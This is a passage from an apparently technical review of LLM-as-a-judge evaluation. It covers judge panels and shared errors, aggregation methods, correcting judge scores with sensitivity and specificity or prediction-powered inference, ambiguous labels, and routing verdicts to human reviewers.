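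This is a fair test of whether a panel can predict how opinion divides. A low figure is less worrying if the aim is to find the best-supported answer, because even a panel of perfect judges who all chose the most common human label would match the spread of human labels badly wherever people disagreed.

### Why weighting the votes changed so little

Kohli found that giving more accurate judges more influence barely improved a panel's accuracy. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on separate items raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI and did not change it on the other three tests. Kohli concludes that no weighting can recover information that the judges don't have.

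Weighting by accuracy was a poor test of this, though, because the weights were too similar. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ran from 64% to 72%. Even the five least accurate judges together outweigh the four most accurate, by about 3.3 to 2.8, so the majority still wins. Weights like these can only break ties, and MNLI had just 11. AlphaNLI and RewardBench have two labels, so nine judges can't tie, which fits the unchanged results there.

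Kohli's other two methods, which could overturn a majority, had mixed results. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without the correct labels. It assumes that the judges err independently, so it can treat shared errors as evidence of accuracy. It lowered accuracy to 70.7% on MNLI and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on three of the tests, by up to 1.4 points, but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

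The best single judge beat all of these methods on every test except MNLI, but Kohli could identify it only by using the correct labels. Qwen was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. For someone without labels, the panel's 72.0% on MNLI was better than the 67.5% they would have averaged by picking one of the nine judges at random.

### What the correlation leaves out

The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces error, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. In the example with trap questions, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.33, which gives nine judges 2.45 effective votes. Nine other judges, also right 68% of the time, would have the same error correlation if they all copied a single verdict on a third of the questions and voted independently on the rest. But their majority would be right 81% of the time, compared with 67%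 in the trap-question example.

No vote can be right on a question that every model gets wrong, so the share of such questions limits a panel's accuracy. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine this share. On competition mathematics, all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations predicted about 2%.

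The question format also affects the ceiling. Chen gave models 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right when the options were given, but without them there were ten that no model got right. In a large pool, some model will usually guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

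### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows each judge's kappa with human verdicts on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
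|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 and cost seven to eight times less at the time. Its advantage over its best member was tiny, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

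The better argument for this panel is that it graded different models more evenly than GPT-3.5 did. On a harder set of questions, the gap between the judge's score and the human score had a standard deviation across the graded models of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A judge's preference for its own answers has less effect when that judge has only one of three votes.

A panel can outperform each of its members even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product descriptions for online shops. The panel was worth about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

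How much a panel helps depends heavily on how evenly matched its members are. Chen had 15 models answer questions and formed all 455 possible trios from them. On average, a trio's majority was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test. On mathematics, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant.

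### Choosing the members

The usual advice is to take judges from different companies, but studies differ on how much this reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. This fits the idea that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

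Lower correlation also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, but reducing each model's error rate to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from lower correlation in 15 open models, whose verdicts they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims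 that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, the share rose slightly.

Measured errors are a better guide to choosing a panel's judges than company names. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for better panels by replacing one or two members. In every case they found a panel that was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and had more varied errors. The judges they added ranked 15th or lower in accuracy, while those they removed ranked in the top six. But they chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so a panel chosen this way would probably gain less on new ones.

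### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2025) attempts to remove shared errors from judges' scores. It treats each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and other influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. The method uses the way judges' scores rise and fall together to estimate several underlying factors, and normally takes the strongest one as quality. It then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

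They tested the method on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was a 26.8% reduction in error, on a set of scored answers. Compared with simple averaging, the reduction on that set was about 9%. Across the six datasets with numerical scores, the published errors give a mean reduction of about 15% compared with averaging. The method was also less sensitive to fake citations added to answers.

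On five of the other six datasets, one of the method's two versions had the highest accuracy, but not always the same one. On one set of preferences, the first version scored 54.3% and the second 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for simple averaging. A user without correct labels wouldn't know which version to choose.

These gains suggest that Kohli was too pessimistic about aggregation, at least for small judges. But the method relies on quality being the strongest shared factor in the judges' scores. If a shared bias varies more from answer to answer than quality does, as in the third row of the previous section's table of variances, the method will estimate the bias instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality when this is a risk.

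### Finding shared errors without labels

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

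This check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, after correction for the models' general tendency to say yes. It misses every case in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Judges trained to avoid contradicting themselves will make more of their shared errors in this way, so finding few contradictions is weak evidence that they share few errors.

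## How can a judge's errors be measured and corrected?

Finding the errors that a search for contradictions misses requires reference labels. A few hundred can be enough to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction and to correct a system's overall score, even though they won't cover every answer the judge has marked.

### From the judge's score to the true score

When a judge marks a system's answers right or wrong, evaluators usually report the share it accepted as the system's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct that figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The judge accepts right answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong answers at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. The share it accepts overall is therefore

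observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 600 of a system's 1,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 540 of those and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so the observed rate is 66%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 60%.

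| True accuracy | Share the judge accepts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 points |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

This judge overestimates the accuracy of systems that are less than 75% accurate and underestimates the accuracy of those above 75%. Given 1,000 answers from a system that is 75% accurate, it wrongly rejects 75 of the 750 right answers and wrongly accepts 75 of the 250 wrong ones, so the errors cancel. A less accurate system produces more wrong answers to accept and fewer right ones to reject, so its score is too high, and the reverse is true of a more accurate system. For any judge, the errors cancel when the system's accuracy is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

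If this judge's error rates are the same for every system, it still ranks the systems correctly, but it shrinks every difference between them to 60% of its true size.

### How precise is the corrected score?

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. The corrected score then contains random error from the test answers, from the right answers in the calibration set and from the wrong ones. Its variance is approximately

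[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here θ is the corrected score and p is the share of the n test answers that the judge accepted. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ right answers, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ wrong ones.

With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score of 60% has a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 66% with an interval from 63% to 69%, which excludes the true figure. Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of test answers, the corrected interval would still run from 52% to 68%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

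The denominator determines how stable the correction is. The table gives the approximate margin of error for a true score of 60%, with the same 200 calibration labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | ±5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.60 | ±8 |
| 96% | 25% | 0.21 | ±20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | ±70 |

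The third row is the typical judge from the Singapore study of feedback on programs. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the observed rate into an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. In the last row, the interval covers every possible score. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the true rate can't be calculated from its verdicts.

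An evaluator with 200 labels could also use them without the judge. If people mark 200 randomly chosen answers and find 60% of them right, the margin of error is about 7 points, slightly smaller than the corrected judge's in the second row. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before the correction can give a smaller margin than the labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. When both are 90%, the correction can do this for systems with true scores between about 17% and 83%.

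None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six models they scored, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

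Correcting a judge takes more labels when its scale has more grades. A yes-or-no judge has two error rates, but a judge with six grades has 30, because it can mistake each grade for any of the other five. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 conference papers on a six-grade scale and gave the middle grades too often. On average, it gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when only 250 deserved it. A correction based on 200 labelled papers lowered the estimate to 265.

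### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts with the judge's average score and adds the average difference between people's labels and the judge's verdicts on a random sample:

estimate = judge's average on N unlabelled answers + average of (label − verdict) on n labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. People then mark another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 120 of them, while the judge accepts 132. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample is 6 points too high, so the estimate of the share of the 10,000 that people would accept is 66% minus 6 points, or 60%.

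When there are many unlabelled answers, nearly all the random error in the corrected estimate comes from the labelled sample. If the judge usually agrees with people, the differences between labels and verdicts vary less than the labels themselves, so the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the labels alone. A poor judge can make the differences vary more than the labels, so a refined version takes a weighted average of the corrected and labels-only estimates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with the best weight, this average never has a higher variance than the labels-only estimate.

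For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, a true score of 60% and unlimited verdicts, 200 labels give these margins:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±8.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.3 |

The correction formula does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. A random sample of labels also gives a direct estimate of the system's accuracy, which the formula does not use.

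The same property makes the formula better when the labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose the system being tested is right 50% of the time, so this judge accepts 60% of its answers. The labels come from an earlier system that was right 75% of the time, where the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. Prediction-powered inference finds no average error to correct and leaves the estimate at 60%, while the formula gives the correct 50%. With the formula, an evaluator can calibrate a judge once and use it on many systems, which would justify the wider margin of error.

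This correction works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the length or style of the answers could alter them, and so could a new version of the judge. A better system may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. If specificity falls from 70% to 50% on the new system's answers, the judge accepts 74% of the answers from a system that is right 60% of the time. Correcting with the old rates gives 73%, which removes almost none of the error.

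One remedy is to estimate separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correct each group's result, and then combine them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. Both approaches leave fewer labels in each group, which makes each group's rates less certain.

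Correcting a judge for a feature such as length is risky because longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this kind of correction started to do harm when the feature's correlation with quality reached 0.22 for a slightly biased judge and 0.60 for a strongly biased one. Labels on a small sample can show whether the correction is likely to help.

### How many labels can a judge save?

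Dorner and colleagues also worked out how far any method of this kind can go. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, n labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, so ρ² is the largest share of the labels that the judge can save. In the running example ρ² is 0.385, which makes 200 labels worth about 325.

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, labels on randomly chosen answers, and estimates that are correct on average. It assumes that the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, the limit applies to judges that are no better than the system they evaluate.

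The limit exists because a judge that meets the condition agrees with the labels no more often than one that accepts everything. It can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes.

| Judge of a system that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with labels | Labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0% |
| Accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 45% of wrong ones | 90% | 18% |
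| Rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones | 90% | 44% |

High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. With 90% agreement, a judge's score for a system can be up to 10 points too high or too low. Two systems could have errors in opposite directions, so the judge is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Real judges seldom err so unevenly, but leading systems often differ by just a few points.

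When Dorner and colleagues tested real judges on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the best possible savings were nearly always below half, and often well below. With yes-or-no scores, the exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of its yes-or-no verdict increased the savings somewhat. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

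The limit matters most for the newest and strongest systems, which have no better model to judge them. It is looser on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the maximum share of labels that prediction-powered inference can save rises from half to three quarters.

### What are the labels worth?

These methods all move the judge's score towards the score the labellers would have given. For example, a perfect judge might be assessing a system that is right 60% of the time, and be calibrated against labellers who mislabel one answer in ten at random. The judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%, because it would seem wrong wherever the labellers were wrong. The correction would then change its estimate of the system's accuracy from the correct 60% to 58%.

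Some items have no single correct label. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on who is speaking and to whom, and a careful rater may find both answers reasonable. Evaluators usually make raters choose one answer anyway and treat the majority's choice as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge.

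In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 20 could reasonably be called either. When people have to choose, they call the ambiguous ones harmless. One judge gets all 80 clear cases right but calls the ambiguous comments toxic, so it agrees with people on 80 comments. Another misses half of the clearly toxic comments but calls the ambiguous ones harmless, so it agrees with people on 90. The usual comparison, which counts agreement, favours the second judge, although it made 10 real mistakes and the first made none.

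Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in comments from the Civil Comments collection. The usual methods selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for ambiguity. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, adding a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose. Someone still has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a comment that could reasonably be called toxic should count as toxic.

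### Do model judges agree with lawyers better than lawyers do?

Even experts marking specific criteria disagree. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 413 legal research questions, each with a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. To choose a judge, they had three attorneys and three models mark 341 criteria across 45 answers, and used the attorneys' majority verdict as the reference label.

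| Marker | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 |
| Attorneys, on average | 83.4% | 0.644 |

The models appear to match the attorneys' majority better than the attorneys do. According to the text, the last row shows the attorneys' agreement with their own majority. This comparison would favour the attorneys, because each helped form that majority.

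The paper's results table, however, describes the same figures as agreement between pairs of attorneys. This reading better explains why the table omits false positives and false negatives for the attorneys, and it changes the conclusion. With three attorneys and two possible verdicts, 83.4% agreement between pairs would mean that all three agreed on about 75% of the criteria. Each attorney would then match the majority about 92% of the time on average, more often than any of the models.

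So the figures don't establish that a model marks better than an attorney. A fairer test would compare each model with one attorney at a time, and compare the attorneys with each other in the same way. The models do seem close to the attorneys, and a panel of three attorneys may be a better standard than any one of them.

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge partly because its errors were fairly balanced, with wrong acceptances on 5.6% of all criteria and wrong rejections on 7.0%. The attorneys' majority had passed 67.7% of the criteria, so the judge accepted about 90% of the criteria that were met (its sensitivity) and rejected about 83% of those that weren't (its specificity). By the correction formula, these errors cancel out for a system that meets 63% of the criteria. A system that met 90% would score about 82%, and one that met 40% would score about 46%. Gemini was stricter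 but slightly better at distinguishing met from unmet criteria, so it might have been the better choice with a correction.

### Which verdicts should go to a person?

A corrected average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the running example, 120 of the 660 accepted answers are wrong, and knowing that 600 answers are truly correct doesn't help someone tell whether the accepted answer they rely on is one of the 120.

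Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of error for each verdict of a panel without using labels. Their method fits a statistical model to the judges' verdicts and takes three warning signs from it:

- the panel as a whole doesn't clearly favour either answer
- individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts would predict
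- the verdict depends on conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers

The method converts each sign to a percentile, so that 0.9 means a stronger warning than on 90% of a reference set of items. With percentiles u, c and s, the risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

One strong warning counts for more in this score than in a plain average. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give a risk of 0.66, while their average is 0.53. Ba and colleagues tested the score on panels of 5 to 17 judges. The table shows the majority verdict's error rate across all items and across the half that each method rated safest.

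| Test | All items | Safest half, best of four simpler measures | Safest half, risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

Simpler uncertainty measures do nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from sorting verdicts by uncertainty at all. On Chatbot Arena, an error rate of 19.5% in the less uncertain half implies about 49% in the more uncertain half, which is barely better than chance. Some of these "errors" probably come from ambiguous items, because each label is a single user's preference.

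A mistake that all the judges share may set off none of the three warnings and so go undetected. The score ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't give the probability that one is wrong. To estimate that probability, an evaluator has to label a random sample of verdicts from each risk level, including the lowest.

With those probabilities, the decision to refer an item to a person becomes a comparison of costs. Review is worthwhile if

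(chance the judge is wrong − chance the reviewer is wrong) × cost of a mistake > cost of the review

If the judge has an 18% chance of being wrong, the reviewer has a 3% chance, and a mistake costs $100, the review is worth up to $15.

A person's sense of which items are hard is a poor guide to where judges need help. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight people and 17 small open models each rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and how severely raters marked that criterion. They counted an item as hard for people or for models if that group's ratings fell unusually far from the predictions.

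People's and models' estimates of overall quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their hardness scores had a correlation of 0.15. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging whether it was coherent was hard for the models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. When the comparison included only the three expert raters and the larger models, agreement about quality improved greatly, but agreement about which items were hard did not.

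This suggests that human reviewers should prioritize checking text against a source over judging coherence. The evidence is indirect, though, because hardness here measures how unpredictable the ratings were, not how often they were wrong. Stronger judges may also have different weaknesses.

Items that the judge refers to people must stay in the final count. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a system gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. If the judge abstains on the hard ones and the evaluator drops them, the system's score rises from 65% to 90%. Labels from referred items also can't replace the random sample that prediction-powered inference needs, because people reviewed those items for being unusual.

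### What a report should state

Published evaluations often leave out the information a reader needs to make any of these corrections. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. They are grouped into five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the testing of possible judges, the final set-up, and the checks on the results.

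Some of the questions cover facts that take a minute to record, such as the judge's exact version (not just "ChatGPT"), the date of use, its settings and the full prompt. Others cover what the criteria miss, whether the test set included difficult cases, and which other models and prompts the evaluators tried. The last question matters because someone who tries ten prompts and reports only the one whose judgments best match people's will probably overstate how well that prompt works on new items.

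Chehbouni and colleagues also warn against assuming that a judge validated on one task will work on another. They ask how evaluators tested the judge's validity, but don't prescribe particular statistics. For a yes-or-no judge, a reader could check the result from the following, which uses the numbers from the running example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The judge | model version, date, settings and full prompt |
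| The uncorrected result | accepted 660 of 1,000 answers |
| The judge's errors | accepted 90 of 100 right answers and rejected 70 of 100 wrong ones |
| The corrected result | 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 70% |
| The labels | who made them, how the answers were chosen, and how often the labellers disagreed |
| Human review | which verdicts went to a person, and how many the person changed |

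The counts in the third row are more useful than a single agreement figure. Agreement on these 200 verdicts is 80%. It would also be 80% for a judge that accepted 70 of the right answers and rejected 90 of the wrong ones, but for that judge an observed rate of 66% would correspond to a true rate of 93%.
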